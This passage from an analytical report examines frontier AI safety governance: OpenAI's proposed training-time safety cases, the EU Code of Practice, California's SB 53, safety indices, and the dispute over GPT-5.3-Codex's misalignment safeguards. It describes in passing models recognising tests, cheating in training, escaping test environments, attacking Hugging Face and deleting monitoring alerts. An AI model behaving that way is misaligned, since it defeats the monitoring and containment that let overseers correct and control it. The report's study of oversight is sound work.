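The decision was also limited in scope. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, and it went ahead with other models in the 6.1 series. On 26 October, it published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to Astra's, and its website lists a GPT-6.1 Sol. thezvi approved of the decision but suggested that the release cycle had become too fast, since OpenAI had been about to replace Astra within weeks of releasing it.

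### Safety cases during training

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed making safety cases a condition for continuing frontier training runs. Astra had exposed that OpenAI's framework set no regular points during training at which someone had to approve the next stage, and the proposal addresses that gap.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of such a case: training should not reward a model for cheating, containment should keep it from affecting outside systems, and monitoring should detect and stop harmful actions. OpenAI also recommended records that nobody can alter and alerts that pause a run automatically. In August, the company had relied on staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss an alert.

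Another recommendation is that developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Astra attempted no attacks in OpenAI's tests, and this would be stronger evidence of good behaviour if measurements also showed that it rarely recognised tests.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities can emerge as models grow. This describes the difficulty fairly, but treating safety cases as an aspiration means the company could continue a run with an incomplete one and still be following its guidelines. thezvi thought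 that full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, though perhaps not enough.

### Reviews between research, internal use and release

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment, and frontier training environments no longer have live internet access. Once staff can use a model, it may have access to the internet, internal messages, code and company systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring at that point.

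These reviews fill a gap in the framework, whose main checkpoint for models below Critical is external release. A review before any internal deployment applies when a model gains access to sensitive systems, even if no one has classified its abilities. If OpenAI follows the rule strictly, a model also stays at its current stage by default when its review is late.

However, further training does not move a model to a new stage, so a model could become much more capable during research without reaching another review, as Astra did before August. OpenAI would have to rely on the safety case to catch that, which makes the aspirational wording of the September guidelines more important. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also arranged for METR to assess alignment and monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning run, so someone outside the company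 should see part of the evidence during the run.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry, under which developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems above agreed levels, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first level would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested comparing models using several tests together with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

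OpenAI argued that such limits should apply to all developers, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. But it could write its own Critical standard without waiting for its rivals. The kind of rule it now proposes would also have required it to forecast Astra's abilities before training. Instead, OpenAI learned from tests in August that it might already have built a Critical model.

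## What the law adds to the companies' own rules

In August 2026 OpenAI judged its own compliance with a framework it had written. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit developers' freedom to do this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their own policies contain. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The code of practice accompanying the EU law sets a default outcome for late or inconclusive risk decisions, while SB 53 leaves the outcome to the developer's framework.

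### How the EU Code treats acceptable risk

The AI Act gives little detail on how a developer should manage "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer should decide whether a risk is acceptable.

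For each main risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be above those the model has reached. The developer also describes in advance, in general terms, the safeguards each tier would require. This rule could help prevent gaps like Anthropic's unspecified ASL-4 safeguards, although a general description can be much shorter than a full standard.

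Before placing a model on the EU market, the developer tests it, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the results with its risk tiers. The developer must leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards.

The Code does not set the size of the safety margin. The earlier biology trial estimated an uplift of 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.62. If a developer considers an uplift of 2 unacceptable and chooses a 25% margin, it accepts estimates up to 1.5, and the model passes. If the developer also allows for a 20% improvement after release, the estimate rises to 1.68 and the model fails. The model also fails if the developer requires the whole interval to be below 2. Each of these approaches includes a safety margin, and the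 developer would have to explain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, why its choice was appropriate.

In their introductory principles, Samwald and colleagues stress precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. This favours a wider margin but does not establish how wide it should be.

### What happens without a finding

Developers that follow the Code may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are "not determined to be acceptable", which covers a missing finding as well as a finding that the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before going ahead. The same duty applies if the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable.

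If model M's laboratory trial runs late and the developer cannot judge the risk without it, M cannot go on the EU market on 10 June. The developer has more discretion if the trial finishes but is inconclusive, because the test under the Code is whether the risk is acceptable, not whether M has crossed a threshold. A developer might accept a 13% chance that M has crossed the threshold if it can justify this under its own tiers and margin.

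The Code mostly leaves missing approvals to the developer's own procedures, since it counts a framework or report as confirmed only when it has the approvals those procedures require. The Code does add some independence. One way a large company can meet the Code's governance rules is to have an executive who monitors risk and isn't also responsible for research or products.

The main weakness of this default is that the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. Under pressure to release, it could describe an unclear result as an acceptable risk. The Code limits this by requiring a detailed justification and by defining "appropriate" measures partly in terms of best practice and the state of the art. A developer with unusually lax tiers could therefore be challenged even if it applied them faithfully.

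The default is also weaker during training. Signatories must complete a full assessment before release and after certain changes, but during development they need only run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as dates or amounts of computing. Read literally, the Code forbids them to continue development unless they have found the risk acceptable. But it does not clearly require a full assessment early in training, so a model could become dangerous between trigger points, as Astra may have done.

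The rule on proceeding has no exception for a developer whose rivals have weaker safeguards. The nearest equivalent, in the security section, exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model.

### When the model report is due

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the developer used, how it decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning.

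The Code allows a developer to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risks.

If M went on sale on 10 June, the developer could submit the full report as late as 1 July, leaving aside public holidays. The late trial results in the earlier example were due the same day. This would not help the developer, because the extension covers only the report. The full assessment must still be complete before the release, and the developer could hardly write the interim justification without that assessment.

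The developer would have to consider whether each of M's monthly updates is a material change. If an update materially changes M's capabilities, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before users get the new version. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month. Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, does not require a new assessment before a material update is released.

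The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty also applies if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. If some facts are missing, the developer must still report on time, say in the report that they are missing, and send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

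### Who has signed

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than companies that prove compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

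The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign, saying the Code restricted innovation. Kroet also pointed out that companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

Meta must therefore still assess and reduce systemic risks despite refusing to sign the Code, but the Code's rule on proceeding does not bind it as a commitment. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and a signatory that departed from the Code could still try to show that it had met the Act's requirements in another way.

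### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, obtain access to models for its own tests, and require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

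The AI Office began with formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing, and monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then conduct its own evaluation of a model.

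On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

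It is unclear how far the Act applies in these cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute its reach. Many of the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a Code that covers a model's whole life, including development before release. If the Act does not apply during development, the Commission would have difficulty enforcing the default for a model like Astra before its launch.

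Enforcement also depends on what the AI Office can check. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. One of those groups, Pour Demain, also found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A small office will struggle to repeat the tests behind a justification for M's release, even if it can read the justification itself.

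### California's duty to follow a published framework

The California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes it as the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under *SB 53*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models that explains how it identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The developer must keep the framework current. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

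The Act lets each developer set its own thresholds and decide what to do if a test is inconclusive, but the developer must then do what it has written.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how they follow their frameworks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed this ban before passing the bill, exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state's emergency office. The attorney general enforces the penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

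The good-faith exemption matters when results are inconclusive. If a developer states that M is below the threshold and a later trial shows it was not, the statement was wrong but may have been reasonable. But a confident public denial would be much harder to defend if the developer's own assessors had told it they could not rule out the danger. A developer that describes its uncertainty takes little legal risk.

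### Why a vague clause is easier to comply with

SB 53 can expose a developer to more legal risk for making a stricter promise, even when the danger to the public is the same. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards unless it can rule out danger, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards where the evidence warrants them". If both release a model like M without safeguards after an inconclusive trial, the first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second can say that it considered safeguards.

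This gives companies a reason to write weaker clauses. Anthropic dropped its rule-out requirement less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law is unlikely to have been the original reason, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before the governor signed the bill.

A developer can also keep a strict clause in a voluntary policy and put more flexible language in the document it publishes to meet the law. Breaking the strict clause might then not violate the statutory framework, although falsely claiming to have followed the clause could still violate the ban on misleading statements. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep separate documents for their legal duties.

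Publication limits how vague developers can make their frameworks, since anyone can compare them with a rival's stricter one. The EU Code could also raise the standard in California. METR (2025) published a template framework that draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on deciding whether risk is acceptable. If a developer adopted a framework like this for both markets and promised not to proceed without a finding of acceptable risk, California could also enforce that promise under SB 53, even though the law itself contains no such default.

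California's lawmakers could require every framework to state what the developer will do if it has made no determination by the planned release date. A company could still choose a lax answer, but it would have to publish that answer. The requirement would reduce the incentive to be vague without lawmakers setting thresholds of their own.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies mainly on developers' own published policies. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Audits make it harder for developers to hide a broken promise, but they work best when the promise is definite. An auditor can check whether a developer added safeguards after failing to rule out danger. If the policy requires the developer only to "consider" safeguards, the auditor may have little to check beyond meeting minutes.

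### One broken clause under each regime

Suppose a developer's framework says "we will treat the model as over the threshold if we cannot rule it out". The trial of model M is inconclusive, and the assessors record that they cannot rule out the danger, but the developer releases M without safeguards anyway.

| Regime | Default for an undecided case | What breaking the clause would mean |
|---|---|---|
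| No applicable law | Only the developer's own | A broken promise, with a cost to the developer's reputation |
| EU, developer that signed the Code | Do not proceed without a finding that the risk is acceptable | A failure to implement its own framework, and a breach of the Code's rule on proceeding if it made no such finding |
| EU, developer that did not sign | None from the Code, though the Act's duties to assess and reduce risk still apply | Evidence that the developer did less than it had itself thought necessary |
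| California | None beyond the developer's own text | A failure to follow its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million, and possibly a misleading statement |
| New York, from 2027 | None beyond the developer's own text | Much the same kind of breach as in California |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The audit does not supply one | A breach that the annual audit could bring to light |

Deleting the clause before the release could be enough in California, as long as the developer published the change and its reasons on time, but not in the EU, where a signatory would still need to find M's risk acceptable. In either place, the developer could also dispute the facts by arguing that it had ruled out the danger, so the assessors' written record would be important evidence.

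The penalties differ even more than the rules. In the earlier example, a ten-week delay to repair M's filters cost $100 million, or about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal the cost of about 17 hours of delay. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A company that considered only these costs would wait for the repair if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was more than one in six. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict M or take it off the European market. Either order could cost the developer more than the fine and, unlike a fine, would reduce the danger.

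## How outsiders judge whether a developer kept to its policy

Regulators can demand a developer's internal documents. Everyone else has to rely on what the company publishes, what its staff disclose, and what it shows to a few invited reviewers. Researchers and campaigners use this material to rate developers, but a rating can answer three different questions:

- Quality: would the written rule protect the public if the developer followed it?
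- Adherence: did the developer follow it?
- Checkability: can anyone outside the company tell?

A rule can be easy for outsiders to check and still be weak. Anthropic published its August Risk Report ten days before the deadline, which anyone can confirm from the date, but a late report would not have stopped a release. Google's requirement for approval by a governance function is stronger, but outsiders cannot check whether it was met because the framework does not identify that function.

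A developer that has no safety policy can still break a promise to write one. Mistral, a European developer, made that promise when it signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists no published framework for it. This kind of breach is easier to establish than most because anyone can see that the document is missing.

Averaging quality and adherence into one grade can mislead. Suppose one developer has a strict rule that would remove 90% of a risk, but follows it in only 20% of cases. Another has a looser rule that would remove 50%, and follows it in 60% of cases. Both average 55%. Yet the strict rule removes about 18% of the risk and the looser one about 30%, because protection depends on the product of the two figures. (All these figures are invented.)

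### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them by domain and then overall.

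The table shows the five companies that had published frameworks. Its last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Safety framework, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C+ |
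| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D+ |

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28. If five experts graded each domain, OpenAI would have 30 grades, and lowering three of them by one step of 0.3 would account for the whole change. The difference is so small that the institute reports a C in its summary and a C+ in its results chapter. The C is correct, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The panel also gained a member between editions, and the institute added two indicators on current harms.

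Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though the company had dropped both its commitment to pause and its rule-out requirement between the two assessments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel judged its framework the most detailed and credited the company for its threat modelling, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its provisions for outside review. A policy can improve in all these respects while becoming weaker in cases where nobody can reach a conclusion about risk.

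The index has no indicator for those cases. Its grades for frameworks cover how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds, applies safeguards and governs the process. The indicator on thresholds is based on whether the company has "if-then" pairs, in which a sign of danger triggers a particular protection. A company can write excellent pairs without explaining what it will do when it cannot tell whether the sign of danger is present.

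The reviewers paid most attention to who approves risk decisions. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and criticised Google for not making clear who can halt a release independently of the executives. Late assessments could lower a grade indirectly, since the institute looks for continuous monitoring. Inconclusive results affect grades mainly through the quality of the evidence, which the institute judges partly by how well companies draw out a model's abilities in tests and whether they run trials with human participants. It found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

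The Future of Life Institute's index contains less evidence about adherence. The institute cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that their official documents are truthful. It also relies on what companies choose to disclose, which can make a candid company look worse. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use of a model, saying that the tests finished "after some period of broad internal use". The institute rightly criticised this, but other companies may do the same without disclosing it.

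Finally, the 2026 grades use evidence from before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra, so they do not show how the companies behaved in the second half of the year.

### Ratings of the written rules

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates the published frameworks themselves. The Future of Life Institute had its own panel do the grading, but it based its framework indicators on SaferAI's and used some of SaferAI's evidence. Agreement between the two ratings would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings.

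Frameworks score badly against criteria of this kind. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still have scored only 51%, but the typical framework could improve a great deal by adopting methods already in use.

METR's December 2025 comparison records which provisions the twelve policies contain, including rules on when to test and when to halt, but gives no grades. Its coverage of these rules makes it the most direct source on late assessments, though a count of provisions does not distinguish a firm deadline from a loose one. The comparison also uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, which both companies have since replaced.

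A written analysis can deal with such differences better than a score. GovAI, for example, pointed out that under version 3.0 Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic attributes this to a lack of well-established organisations that could review all its reports. GovAI replied that the company could help create them by committing to work with them. It also suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level, which would settle some cases where approval is missing or disputed.

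The Midas Project, a watchdog group, focuses on whether AI companies follow their safety policies. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to those policies and what the group considers violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. A list of alleged violations can't establish how common this is, because nobody compiles a list of the times companies kept their commitments. But it can identify cases worth investigating, including the group's best-known complaint.

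### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The model was OpenAI's first release at its High level in cybersecurity.

The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI announced refusals, conversation monitoring and identity checks with the model, but these mostly address the danger of people using it for attacks.

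OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before its staff use a High cyber model on a large scale. The two sides read this rule differently:

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High classification in cybersecurity | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy, the ability to act for long periods without human direction |
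| What this means for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed the safeguards | OpenAI needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy |
| Status of OpenAI's explanation in the system card | An exception that the framework does not contain | A clarification of what the framework always meant |

OpenAI told Fortune that the watchdog had misread the framework but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intention in the system card published with the model.

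The purpose of the safeguards partly supports OpenAI's reading. A model that can find software flaws but needs a person to direct each stage of an attack has fewer opportunities to cause serious harm by itself, so requiring the same protections against it as against a highly autonomous model might be wasteful.

However, OpenAI justified its High cyber threshold partly by the danger that a model could escape isolation or monitoring. A model could do this in a short test, without long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex deleted alerts in a simulated network, but this is only a partial example because OpenAI had asked it to attack that network.

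The framework's structure also supports The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for its "tracked categories" of risk, which include cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy is only a "research category", which OpenAI intends to study further. On OpenAI's reading, a firm duty in cybersecurity would depend on long-range autonomy, for which the framework sets no comparable threshold.

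OpenAI added to the difficulty by saying in the system card's introduction that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Without further explanation, most readers would take this to mean every safeguard the framework lists at that level.

OpenAI could also have argued that the duties attached to High did not strictly apply, because it had classified the model as High only as a precaution and had not found that the model reached that level. That argument would have protected OpenAI in this dispute but made its precautionary classifications much less useful. If a company can choose which duties come with a label, outsiders cannot infer from the label how well the company has protected a model.

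### What would settle it

The public wording supports The Midas Project's reading better, but this does not prove that the safeguards were missing. According to Fortune, the group said only that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. Outsiders would need some of the following evidence:

- The date on which large-scale internal use began, and a list of the safeguards against misalignment in place that day. If they were adequate, OpenAI complied under either reading.
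- Drafts or internal guidance from before the model's classification. If these link the safeguards to long-range autonomy, OpenAI was explaining an existing rule. If they do not, it is more likely that the company found the exception when it needed one.
- Tests of the model's long-range autonomy, with the result that OpenAI would have considered too high. Its reading excuses it only if the model was below that level.
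- The Safety Advisory Group's advice, which might show whether anyone raised the issue before release.

OpenAI had never before applied the High cyber rules to a release, so outsiders have no past practice to compare. They could instead borrow a principle that courts use for contracts and interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. A safety framework is not a contract with the public, but the principle would give companies a reason to remove ambiguities before they matter. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, but it explained its interpretation in the system card, which became public only when the model was already being released.

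Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The attack is evidence that OpenAI's protections were inadequate in July, but not of which protections GPT-5.3-Codex had in February.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring some of this evidence to light if it reaches the stage at which the parties exchange documents.

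### Outside reviews of risk reports

An outside reviewer with access to internal evidence can do much more than a rating organisation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has the most detailed rules for such reviews, although it requires the reviews only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic gives the reviewer a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, except where the law requires removal or the company would otherwise lose legal rights. The reviewer then publishes an assessment that covers the report's reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

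Reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic wants reviewers who have reason to be candid, and its example of a bad choice is a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. This does not rule out reviewers who earn part of their income from AI developers. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

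This kind of review suits inconclusive results because the reviewer can disagree with the developer's reading of the evidence without accusing it of breaking a rule. In its review of Anthropic's August report, for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but had doubts about the early warning threshold, a combination that no single grade could have expressed.

Reviews help less with late decisions. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. By then the executives have normally approved the report, and the models it covers may have been in use for months.

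Anthropic's November finding also makes it unclear when a review is required. That depends on whether a model covered by the Risk Report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but the finding was based on models Anthropic had not yet built. If the next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027, covers only models that Anthropic places below the threshold, it could argue that it does not need a review.

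Anthropic's yearly procedural review is the only one of these methods designed to find a missed deadline or a missing signature. Its scope explicitly excludes the quality of the decisions, so a company that followed the procedure but approved a dangerous model would pass.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the reviewers look. Suppose a company made 40 decisions in a year, two of them broke its policy, and the reviewers check ten at random. They have about a 44% chance of finding at least one breach, since the chance of missing both is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%. Finding none would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the company had kept to its policy.

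| Method | Quality of the rule | Adherence | Inconclusive, late or unapproved decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Graded | Partly, from public evidence | Approval directly; lateness and uncertainty only through broader indicators |
| SaferAI's ratings | Scored | Not the main purpose | Only as part of general risk management |
| METR's comparison | Described, without grades | Not covered | Records rules on timing and halting |
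| The Midas Project's dashboard | Tracks changes to policies | Tracks alleged violations | Covers them if someone notices a breach |
| Outside review of an Anthropic Risk Report | Not the main purpose | Partly, through access to internal evidence | Well suited to uncertainty, less to lateness |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Not covered | Main purpose | Could find late reports and missing approvals |

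An index could add an indicator for what the policy requires if the developer has made no determination by the planned release date. Anthropic's grade on that indicator should have fallen after February 2026, because version 2.2 of its policy had a strict rule for inconclusive results and version 3 has none.

### A checklist for a new case

When a developer releases a model, readers can make a first assessment from its policy, system card and announcements by asking seven questions:

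1. Which version of the policy was in force? It should be the version that applied on the day of the decision, and even careful comparisons can get this wrong. The AI Safety Index cites version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy and evidence up to 3 June, but Anthropic had updated the policy on 26 May. Meta replaced its 2025 framework with a new one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026.
2. What are the dates? The important ones are when the tests ended, when the developer made its finding, when the safeguards were ready, and when staff and the public began using the model. A release date alone cannot show whether things happened in the right order.
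3. What exactly did the developer find? "Reached the threshold", "treated as over the threshold" and "not crossed" are different findings, and executives or journalists may blur them.
4. What uncertainty did it state? A useful statement explains which evidence is missing and what result would change the finding.
5. Which safeguards were in place? Readers should compare them with each requirement in the policy, and consider internal use separately from release.
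6. Who approved the decision? An adviser's agreement is not the same as approval by the person with authority to decide.
7. What deviations did the developer disclose? Some may appear under another name, such as a clarification. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, but generally does so in its next Risk Report, which may be months later.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and the announcements around it give these answers:

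| Question | Public record | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Preparedness Framework, version 2, from April 2025 | Whether OpenAI's clarification was really an amendment |
| Dates | Release on 5 February 2026 | When large-scale internal use began |
| Finding | Treated as High in cybersecurity and biology; below High in AI self-improvement | Nothing important |
| Uncertainty | No definitive evidence that the model reached High in cybersecurity | How likely OpenAI thought it was |
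| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, rerouting of risky requests and identity checks | Which safeguards against misalignment applied to internal use |
| Approval | The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient | Whether any member disagreed |
| Deviations | OpenAI described its reading as a clarification | Whether it broke the framework |

OpenAI states its finding and its uncertainty well. Most of the gaps concern what happened inside the company before the release, which is also what the disputed clause covers. Because that question remains open, the case is neither proof of a breach nor evidence of compliance.

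### What outsiders still cannot see

Companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting a model's weights, so the Future of Life Institute does not try to assess it. Outsiders also cannot see a company's unpublished tests, its unreleased models, or most disagreements among its advisers. If a developer postpones a risk decision about an internal model, there may be no public sign of the delay for months.

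Such information can get out through employees. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of them. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports of breaches. If an investigation confirms a breach with a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board but only "may" tell the public. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The index's reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies.

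Not every framework provides for formal audits. OpenAI requires independent audits of its security for High models, but these would not establish whether it had classified a model correctly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI describe no audit function.

A developer could also let in embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but have continuing access inside the company. METR has come close to this role with its eleven-week study at Anthropic and its arrangement to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

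The main advantage of monthly checks over a yearly review is speed. With a yearly review, a breach at a random time of year would go unexamined for six months on average, long enough for the imaginary model M's effective compute to grow 3.8-fold. An evaluator who checked every month would find it after about two weeks on average, if the records showed it, and could ask why it happened before the developer built further models on M.

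An embedded evaluator could also have settled much of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by recording when internal use began and which safeguards were running. The terms of access would determine whether the public learned of it. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testers' independence is often limited, because developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay them and because other companies disclose little about testers' freedom to publish. A contract could partly address this by letting the evaluator publish a short statement whenever a planned release date passes without a determination. It would need to give only the date, the missing decision and whether the model was already in use, so it would reveal few trade secrets.
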